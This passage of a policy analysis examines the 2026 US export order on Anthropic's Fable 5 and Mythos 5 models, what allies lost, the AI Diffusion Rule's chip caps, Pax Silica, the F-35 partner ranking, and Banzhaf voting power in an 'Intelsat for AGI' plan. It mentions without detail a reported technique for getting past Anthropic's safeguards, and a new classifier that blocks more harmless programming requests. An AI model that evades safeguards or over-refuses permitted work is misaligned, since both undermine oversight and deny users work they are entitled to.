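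Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the fullest official answer at a House hearing in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

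The order, its scope, its dates and the existence of Amazon's report are confirmed, but the account of SK Telecom's part comes from anonymous officials. The two accounts can both be true. Amazon's report more likely triggered the order, because the order came a day after Jassy's calls and the government lifted it after Anthropic had blocked the reported technique. The Korean affair would explain why officials were already considering export controls and why they trusted Anthropic so little.

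### A return in two stages

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On Wednesday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and President Trump sat at the same table at the G7 summit in France. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat.

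Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. In a letter dated 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian working for one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 again while Anthropic's partners in Canada were still waiting for access.

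Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained an additional classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says this classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. DW reports, based on a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The company also publicly promised to give officials computing power for their tests and earlier access to its most capable new models.

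Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. SC Media UK reported that this followed the introduction of a "nationality-verification regime". But Anthropic's detailed account describes no such system, and Lutnick's withdrawal had removed the reason for one.

Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 with the public release of Fable 5. A licence was no longer required, but the company wrote that it was still coordinating their access with the US government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then there was a newer version, which ENISA did not have.

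### What allies lost and whom they could ask

The order made no exception for any ally. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it shut out cyber defenders working for America's international partners. Beyond the general public, the known losses are as follows:

- **South Korea:** Government agencies and companies that had recently joined Project Glasswing lost Mythos, according to Hong (2026), in *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*.
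- **Canada:** The federal government had announced its access to Mythos less than two weeks earlier, as Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reported. The order covered it, though Ottawa does not seem to have confirmed the loss.
- **Britain:** The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the most advanced AI in the world "was cut off for everyone in Britain". A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the country's AI Security Institute had tested both models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear whether the institute kept any access under the order.
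- **European institutions:** The Next Web lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that lost access. The same article describes ENISA as still negotiating for Mythos days before the order, and the September start of its tests suggests that it had no access to lose.

There is no public sign that Washington consulted any ally beforehand. The detailed accounts of 11 and 12 June by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan mention no call to a foreign government. Kessler told the House committee that the order had no interagency review and needed no formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy Departments. Allies would normally raise objections through the State Department, so their views were unlikely to have been heard even indirectly.

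Allies also had no way to appeal. The order required Anthropic, not the foreign user, to obtain a licence, and the company did not know what would satisfy the department. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to grant a licence or lift the order, and who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The one known court challenge came from a customer, Legion, a legal AI start-up whose developers in Canada had lost access. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

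Allied governments still lobbied Washington. Downing Street asked for a British exemption. City AM cites a *Telegraph* source who gave the request "zero chance", and officials who said any relief would probably apply to every country at once. The Next Web treats the "zero chance" remark as a flat refusal, but it came from one unnamed person, and Washington may never have answered formally. The European Union also held talks with the White House. Neither effort won an exemption, though both may have added to the pressure to settle.

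In public, allied politicians objected more to their dependence on American providers than to the lack of warning. On 14 June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). The European Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that such models raise serious security concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. A day later, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity rather than a security risk, according to Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* (2026).

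Political rivals called for European self-reliance, including Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of President Macron's party, and the nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). Amodei urged the leaders at the G7 to "resist the temptation to splinter".

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a few partners, at the government's request, on the day Lutnick approved the first users of Mythos 5. OpenAI described the limit as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. According to Axios, it also said the government's reviews were not sustainable. For the next few days, an organisation in an allied country could not get either company's newest model simply by paying for it.

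Lutnick's order took a product away from people already using it, while OpenAI delayed one that nobody outside the company relied on yet. OpenAI's limit also applied regardless of nationality, so an American company that was not a partner had to wait just as one in Seoul did. Such a delay does less immediate damage to allies, but their companies, unlike Legion, had no order to challenge in court.

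Kessler's testimony suggests that the order made such requests more persuasive. When a member asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

### An emergency measure or a verdict on allied standing

Supporters of the order can describe it as an emergency power that worked. Officials heard from a credible source that a widely available product could help attackers, and Anthropic would not pause it. They used the quickest legal tool they had and lifted the order once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Americans lost access along with everyone else, so it is hard to call the result discrimination against allies. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent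 process set out in law.

The order was broader than the danger Lutnick named, which weakens this account. The rule he invoked deals with military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accept that the concern had some factual basis, but find no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government also took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over abilities available elsewhere. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". A court might have agreed, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued.

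Critics abroad saw the order as proof that being an ally counted for nothing. The list of 26 June is better evidence for this than the events of 12 June, which show little because officials were in a hurry and may have wanted to shut off the models for everybody. By 26 June the department had had two weeks, and it was choosing trusted users by name. It could have added Canada's government or Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test the models. The list is not public, but by Anthropic's description the approved organisations were American. So when officials did distinguish between users, they put American organisations first, and no ally had a right that could have changed that priority.

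Both readings can therefore be correct. The government may have faced a real emergency, and its allies still had no legal standing in how it responded. They had some political influence, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much it contributed to the reversal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order as part of a wider shift in which decisions about access to AI move from open politics into national security. If that is right, allies will find it harder to exert influence, because fewer decisions will be public before they take effect.

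One case does not support much further generalisation. The administration was already fighting with Anthropic and might have been gentler with a company it liked, as its milder treatment of OpenAI perhaps suggests. The shutdown was also short, and allies could use Anthropic's slightly worse older models throughout. A year-long order covering every American model would be a very different test of how much allies could endure and how hard they would push back. Most importantly, the United States had not promised any ally access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so the episode is good evidence of how it treats allies without such a promise, but not of whether it would have kept a written one.

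## How partner states are ranked

The list of 26 June 2026 put American organisations ahead of foreign ones but did not rank the foreign ones. A lead state that supplies dozens of countries has to rank them, because it trusts some more than others and cannot inspect every shipment. It can do so by alliance status, by what they contribute, by how well they protect what they receive, or by loyalty. These criteria favour different countries and give those left out different reasons to comply, bargain or seek other suppliers.

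### What each criterion rewards

Alliance status is the easiest criterion to apply, since treaties are public. But it depends on decisions governments made decades ago, so a country without a treaty can do little to improve its position before the next generation of chips, and will probably lobby for an exception or look for another supplier. Status is also a crude guide to risk, because an ally's customs officers may be less careful than a neutral country's.

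Ranking by contribution rewards states that supply money, minerals, energy or factories. A low-ranked state can raise its rank by offering more. If it controls something scarce, it can also withhold that resource until it gets better terms. The method becomes a problem for the lead state later, when it wants to demote a partner whose contribution it has come to need.

Ranking partners by security standards rewards verifiable precautions, such as guarded data centres and enforced export controls. This criterion probably improves safety more than the others, because a state can raise its rank by making theft less likely. But the lead state writes the standard and judges who meets it, so it can demand more after a partner has paid to comply. Some governments will also pass the required laws without enforcing them.

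Loyalty means staying out of a rival power's organisations and refusing its equipment. A government can promise this and still trade quietly with that rival. A government that has something both powers want may do best by joining both camps and letting them compete for it, as Kazakhstan did in 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Most rankings mix these criteria. The most detailed US ranking for AI is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, to any country, but relaxed this requirement by different amounts for different groups of countries.

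| | Favoured countries | Middle group | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 18 besides the United States | All other countries | 22 countries and Macau |
| Advanced chips | No licence if the buyer certifies how it will use them | Licence, normally approved until the country reaches its cap of about 50,000 H100s | Licence, normally refused |
| Company authorisations | Build in most of the world, within geographical limits | Up to about 320,000 H100s per company in each country by 2027 | None |
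| Weights of the most advanced unpublished models | No licence if the recipient meets security conditions | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |

BIS used two tests to choose the favoured countries. For security, the government had to have measures against the diversion of chips or weights to forbidden users. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the common interests of the United States and its allies, which is closer to a test of loyalty.

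The ranking did not match American alliances. The favoured group included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, whose defence treaty the United States had ended in 1979. The middle group included Thailand, Israel and the Philippines, the first partner in the San Francisco System. It also included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland, Portugal and Turkey, and 17 of the European Union's 27.

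A company's rank depended on its ultimate parent as well as its location. A data-centre operator in France could buy chips without a licence if its parent was French or Japanese, but an Emirati group's French subsidiary could not. BIS wanted to stop companies from improving their rank by opening an office in a higher-ranked country.

#### The chip caps

BIS measured the caps in TPP, as it later did in the November 2026 rule on data centres. Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. At about 15,800 TPP for each Nvidia H100, that gives:

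790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, has the same figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation, then refuse them. A government could double its allocation by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. No country had done so when BIS added the rule to its regulations, and the space for the names of countries that had was blank in its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

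A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's allocation, so these small orders did not use it up.

#### The company authorisations

A company could escape the country caps by passing a security review. If it came from a favoured country, it could apply for "universal" status, which would let it build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A large American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's whole basic allocation.

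Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" status separately for each country where they wanted to build. Their limit started at about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025 and rose in steps to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these amounts to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing cluster needed to train the most advanced model.

The country caps mainly limited companies that had not passed the review, because an authorised company's chips did not count towards the country's allocation. Several companies could be authorised in one country, and a single Indian company with national status could have owned more than six times as many chips by 2027 as all the unauthorised buyers in India together. A middle-group government that wanted data centres on its territory could often have got them fastest by inviting an American company to build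 and own them.

To buy without a licence, a company in a favoured country had to certify that it would not rent customers from outside the group enough computing power to train a frontier model, unless BIS agreed. Without that agreement, an operator in Norway would have had to turn away an Indian developer that wanted to train such a model. BIS thus relied on companies in its closest partner countries to enforce limits on other countries, although the partners' governments had no vote on how countries were ranked.

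#### The control on model weights

The rule on weights applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS used training computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. It exempted any unpublished model less capable than the best published one, because an adversary would have no reason to steal it.

BIS's default was to refuse licences to send model weights outside the favoured group, because a single leak may be permanent. Companies headquartered inside the group could still store weights elsewhere if they took specified precautions. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers produced abroad on chips made with American technology. If an Indian developer trained such a model in India on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Singaporean company's data centre, and BIS would normally have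 refused.

BIS placed no new limits on hosted access, so a company in Jakarta could have kept using American models over the internet regardless of Indonesia's rank. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department limited hosted access to the two Claude models, and its order applied equally to users in Tokyo, London and Jakarta.

#### Objections and the case for caps

On the day BIS announced the rule, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners for technology and trade, said in a joint statement that they were concerned about its limits on selected member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Virkkunen said almost exactly the same about the Claude order 17 months later. The EU is a single market, but a company with data centres in both Germany and Poland would have faced different American licensing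 rules in each country.

Middle-group countries could also complain that the cap was the same regardless of their size. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's analysis, highlights the "one across-the-board allocation for every country". India, with 1.4 billion people, would have had the same basic allocation as Luxembourg.

The argument for caps is that they deter diversion and limit the damage when it happens. According to BIS, credible public reports showed that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in a range of countries without controls. Even if every licensed chip in a middle-group country ended up in China, the loss would be about 50,000 H100s over three years, fewer than BIS thought a frontier training run would need. A low country cap also gave companies a strong reason to accept the security review, as BIS intended.

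This seems a good argument for some limit, but a weaker one for the same limit everywhere. BIS published no evidence in the rule that chips were more likely to leak from Portugal than from Spain. The caps would also have done little against small-scale smuggling, because a smuggler could have set up several buyers and ordered up to 1,700 chips for each without a licence. Chips that a country lost or resold would also have stopped counting towards its allocation, so it could have imported more to replace them.

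BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how the caps would have worked. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but shortly before then the Trump administration told enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, which The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) treats as mostly a formality.

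### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

Under the Diffusion Rule, Washington would have assigned every country a place. The Trump administration has instead invited countries to sign declarations. According to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) by ITIF, an American technology think tank, seven states signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Elcano Royal Institute also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders. The Korea Herald's *US, S. Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race* reports that both countries took part in the summit but did not sign, which explains the discrepancy.

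The declaration's signatories agreed to cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models". They also said they would "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This is the closest the declaration comes to an American promise of access, and it is very weak because it isn't binding and doesn't define a trusted partner. Six months later, the Commerce Department barred citizens of the other six founding states from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

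Some countries ranked differently here than under the Diffusion Rule. Israel and Singapore, which BIS had put in the middle group, became founders. Canada and Taiwan, both in the favoured group, started as guests, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. A ranking by contribution alone would have put Taiwan near the top because of its chip factories. Its lower place is more likely due to its disputed diplomatic status than to any shortfall in what it supplies.

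Pax Silica's membership grew fast after India signed in February 2026. Ten more members joined at a summit in Washington in June, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*. Five were Latin American (Panama, El Salvador, Costa Rica, Chile and Argentina), and the others were Kazakhstan, the European Union and three of its member states, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. By August there were 25 signatories. The European Commission's 25 June notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), describes the aim as better coordination among "trusted allies and partners". On that date, Europeans had been without both Claude models for almost two weeks.

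The June summit also produced a separate, looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement, with 35 signatories. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. It gives governments that want good relations with Washington a weak incentive to be lenient with American developers at home, since the commitment is symbolic and signatories receive little in return.

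Members of Pax Silica itself can expect somewhat more, including shared investment opportunities in AI projects. In an analysis of India's interests, Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some commentators see the group as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. If they are right, a country might join mainly to avoid being cut off. The State Department has consistently presented the project as more about AI than chips.

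The UAE has benefited from American policy despite having no defence treaty with the United States. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, praised its "courage" at the time of the June summit and said he would reaffirm how much the United States valued the relationship, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). In July, BIS gave the country more favourable treatment under its export regulations. Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE still need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will grant one, and companies on an approved list don't need one. Under the Diffusion Rule, the UAE would have had the same basic cap as any other middle-group country.

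### The draft letter on joining China's organisation

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and then the rival, China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It was the only country known to have joined both. On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they must choose. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, quotes the warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". In the draft, officials describe Pax Silica as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", without naming China.

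There is no public confirmation that the State Department sent the letter. The draft had no date, Reuters could not learn when it would be sent or whether the wording would change, and the department declined to comment on leaked documents. The draft is therefore evidence of what some officials wanted in August and should not count as a rule that members must follow.

The letter would be hard to enforce even if it were sent unchanged. Because the declaration is non-binding, Washington could do little about a breach beyond withholding investment or using its export controls. Kazakhstan also has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, and China has already used its near-monopolies in such minerals to retaliate in the tariff dispute. Expelling Kazakhstan for disloyalty would therefore sacrifice part of the reason for recruiting it. But a mild response would encourage other mineral producers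 to join both groups too.

### The November 2026 declaration and the new chip licences

On 15 November 2026, members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), has ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. Early reports, based on a *Financial Times* article, described nine signatories. NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains* lists those nine, without Singapore.

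Most of the declaration defines two terms. "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, networks and energy systems that those supply chains depend on. The signatories call protecting both a "shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence" for some participants.

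The *Financial Times* also reported that the signatories would draw up a joint list of technologies to protect, but the published text does not mention one. A working group might still produce it. The list could matter a good deal because it would give partners a say in what counts as sensitive, which BIS currently decides alone. For now, the declaration has no procedure for voting or complaints and no duty to consult. It also has no clause against joining China's organisation, though officials had been considering that demand three months earlier. China's foreign ministry nevertheless objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", as paraphrased in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

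Export law treats the ten signatories very differently, although they appear as equals in the text. Within a day of the signing, BIS released the rule on foreign data centres, which also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies even though Singapore had helped to found Pax Silica and had just promised to protect sensitive technology, and Thailand is one of America's oldest treaty allies in Asia.

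These five bring the number of countries to which shipments need a licence, whoever the buyer is, to about 45, according to The Legal 500. Shipments to the five are exempt if the final user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor more easily than a Malaysian one can. The Diffusion Rule would have similarly favoured American owners, but it would have capped shipments to most of the world, while the new rule targets five countries with a suspected problem.

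This targeting makes the ranking easier to defend, since a country without a record of diversion avoids the extra requirement. It also gives the five a clear reason to tighten their own controls, and Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports looks like a step in that direction. However, BIS has not published a standard for removing a country from the list. A government that cannot tell what would be enough may instead lobby Washington or buy chips from someone else.

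### Contribution and its limits in the F-35 programme

The F-35 fighter programme is the best-known case of the United States openly ranking partners by how much they paid. Eight countries helped to fund the aircraft's development from the early 2000s. Britain, the only Level 1 partner, committed about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands joined at Level 2 with about $1 billion and $800 million. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey each paid less than $200 million to join at Level 3. Partners at higher levels had more staff in the programme office and more influence over the design. Companies in all eight countries could compete for the work.

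Britain soon found that its money had not bought control of the software. It wanted to maintain and upgrade its aircraft, and fit its own weapons, without asking Washington each time. It thought this required access to the source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers edit. In March 2006 the British procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a Senate committee that Britain could not buy the aircraft without the technology to operate it independently. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced in May that they had agreed on the principle of British "operational sovereignty", and Britain signed up for the next phase in December. But in 2009 an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code.

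Britain's threat to leave was credible enough to win a presidential statement and some practical arrangements. Under one of these, British staff later worked with Australians and Canadians at a laboratory in Florida on the data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. The United States kept final authority over the core software. Israel was never one of the eight paying partners, but its political closeness to the United States and a separate bargain won it permission to install its own electronic systems, a freedom that Britain, the largest foreign contributor, had struggled to get.

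Turkey's case shows how concerns about loyalty and security can outweigh a partner's contribution. Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002, its companies made about 900 of the aircraft's parts, and it had paid for jets that were already coming off the production line. But it also bought S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. The first parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and the White House announced Turkey's removal from the programme five days later. American officials argued that Russia could use the S-400's radar to learn how to detect the F-35. That concern was reasonable, but the purchase was also disloyal for a NATO member, and Washington had spent months warning Ankara against it. Turkey remained in NATO but lost its aircraft, including those it had paid for.

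Turkey's removal from the F-35 program was also costly for the other partners. The Pentagon estimated that finding new suppliers would cost $500 million to $600 million, and new aircraft still contained some Turkish parts for years because replacements were not ready. Turkey kept developing its own fighter, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain, the most senior foreign partner in the F-35 program.

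The United States could remove Turkey from the F-35 program because other companies could learn to make the parts that Turkish companies supplied. In AI, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States would find those machines far harder to replace, whatever rank it gave the Netherlands.

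## Votes, vetoes and reserved decisions

Paying for the F-35 gave Britain some influence but no control over the source code. Partners in a shared AI project could ask for votes as well as a product, and some proposals would give them both. A vote could be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on how many votes the other members have, how many a decision needs, and which questions the lead state agrees to put to a vote.

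### Weighted votes and the Banzhaf index

Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, usually in proportion to how much they invest or use. The decision threshold is the share of votes needed to pass a decision. A member has a veto if it can block a decision by itself, either because the rules allow it or because the others cannot reach the threshold without it. A reserved decision is one that a single member keeps for itself instead of putting it to a common vote, as the United States did with decisions about the F-35's source code.

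A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose a lead state has 52 votes, four partners have 12 each, and a decision needs more than 50. The lead state can pass whatever it likes, while the four partners together can neither block a decision nor pass one themselves, even though they hold 48% of the votes.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this difference. To calculate it, one lists every possible coalition of yes voters and marks those that reach the threshold as winning. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The member's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

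Five members can form 32 coalitions, including the empty one. The 16 that exclude the lead state always lose because they have at most 48 votes. The other 16 consist of the lead state and zero to four partners, and have 52, 64, 76, 88 or 100 votes.

At a threshold of 60, the lead state needs one partner, so 15 of its 16 coalitions win, and it is critical in all 15. A partner is critical only when it is the lead state's sole companion, which happens once for each of the four. That makes 19 critical cases in total:

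Lead state: 15 ÷ 19 ≈ 79%
Each partner: 1 ÷ 19 ≈ 5%

At 67, the lead state needs two partners. There are six coalitions with exactly two partners, four with three and one with all four, so 11 win, and the lead state is critical in each. Partners are critical only in the six coalitions that contain exactly two of them, which gives 12 cases, or three per partner:

Lead state: 11 ÷ 23 ≈ 48%
Each partner: 3 ÷ 23 ≈ 13%

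The same count for other thresholds gives the following results.

| Votes needed | Partners the lead state needs | Lead state's index | Each partner's index | Partners needed to block | Winning coalitions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | None | 100% | 0% | They cannot | 16 |
| 60 | 1 | 15/19 (79%) | 1/19 (5%) | 4 | 15 |
| 67 | 2 | 11/23 (48%) | 3/23 (13%) | 3 | 11 |
| 80 | 3 | 5/17 (29%) | 3/17 (18%) | 2 | 5 |
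| 90 | 4 | 1/5 (20%) | 1/5 (20%) | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 90, every member has a veto and an index of 20%, even though the lead state has more than four times as many votes as any other member. But the members are equal only in their power to block, since only one of the 32 possible coalitions, the one containing all five members, can pass anything. Nothing passes without the lead state at any threshold in the table, so raising the threshold helps partners block decisions but doesn't help them pass any.

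The index treats all coalitions as equally likely, but some governments tend to vote together. If two of the partners nearly always side with the lead state, a threshold of 67 hardly constrains it. The index also leaves out who drafts the proposals and what happens when no proposal passes. For example, a high threshold lets a few partners block a training run that needs the members' approval, but it protects a run that goes ahead unless the members vote to halt it.

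### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

Forethought, a research organisation, sets out one of the most concrete voting plans for frontier AI in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is named after Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. The author calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

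The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the semiconductor supply chain depends on. Taiwan is at least as essential to that chain, but the plan leaves it out to make China more likely to join later as an ordinary member.

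Members would buy equity, and votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other members | 23% |

Companies could buy some of the last 23% and share in the profits, but they would get no votes. The board would consist of countries with more than 1% of the investment. The plan has no rule for how the eight founders would divide their 15%. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would be well below the 1% threshold for a seat.

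Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. In the plan's draft treaty, these include which company develops the AI, what limits to put on the values it is trained to follow, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and how to amend the treaty.

The list does not include starting or halting a training run. The project would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, and partners might write conditions for training into it. Otherwise, Washington would decide. The plan therefore gives partners more say over release than over training.

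#### Rival training and non-members

The project is meant to have a monopoly. Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computational operations, ten times the level at which the Diffusion Rule controlled weights. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model could not automate much of AI research. The project could change the limit over time.

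A simple majority would decide whether to approve a member's own training run, since that is not on the list of major decisions either. The United States could therefore block a large run in Canada or Germany, but they could not block an American one in Texas. The ban would also apply to American companies, but their government would control the exceptions. This would give the United States direct power over foreign training, which it now influences only indirectly, through chip exports.

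A non-member country would be in good standing if it had verifiably not trained above the limit without permission and had not attacked members, for instance by hacking them. It would receive part of the profits, paid access to models that the project chose to open up, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The 10% reserve would go to these countries, with half divided equally and half by population. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country was in good standing, and that country would probably have no say.

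#### What two-thirds would mean

The worked example above suggests that a two-thirds rule would cut the lead state's index from 100% to 48%. But the partners in that example have 48 votes, while the eight founders here have 15. The result also depends on what total the two-thirds is measured against, which the plan doesn't specify.

It could mean two-thirds of the votes that members actually hold. When the project begins and only the founders have bought in, the American share would be:

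52 ÷ 67 ≈ 78%

The United States could then pass any two-thirds vote alone. Its share would fall below two-thirds only if the total exceeded 78 votes, which would require countries other than the founders to hold more than 11. They might never reach that number if companies bought most of the equity on sale, because company shares carry no votes. The reserved 10% could supply the missing votes, but the draft treaty does not clearly give votes to countries that stay outside the project.

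Alternatively, it could mean two-thirds of all equity, including shares that are unsold or carry no vote. The United States would then need another 14.7 points, and the other founders have 15 between them. If they held equal shares of about 1.9 points each, losing even one would leave the coalition at 65.1%, so each founder would have a veto until other countries bought in. Because the fraction is undefined, it is unclear whether Britain could block a model's release alone or would have no power over it.

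The requirement for the founders' agreement makes this ambiguity much less serious. Two-thirds of nine is six, so the United States would need five of the other eight, and any four could block. Suppose again that only the founders hold votes and that the United States has two-thirds by itself. There are 93 ways to combine it with at least five of the eight, and it is critical in all of them. Each partner is critical in the 35 coalitions where it and exactly four others join the United States:

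United States: 93 ÷ (93 + 8 × 35) = 93 ÷ 373 ≈ 25%
Each other founder: 35 ÷ 373 ≈ 9%

The draft treaty, however, omits the founders' agreement and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. This may be an oversight, since the treaty is supposed to set out the same plan. If governments adopted the draft as written, the American index for major decisions in the early period could be 100% instead of 25%, and the United States could amend the treaty alone. Later, when other countries had bought in, it could outvote all eight other founders with the support of one investor, possibly China, holding 15 points.

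Forethought defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility. It argues that the United States would otherwise most likely dominate AI without any partners, so a plan that Washington would reject protects nobody. That is a fair argument for letting Washington decide most questions, but it doesn't justify weak rules for the few questions on which the plan is supposed to constrain the United States. Those constraints depend on one clause that is missing from the treaty.

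### How Intelsat was governed

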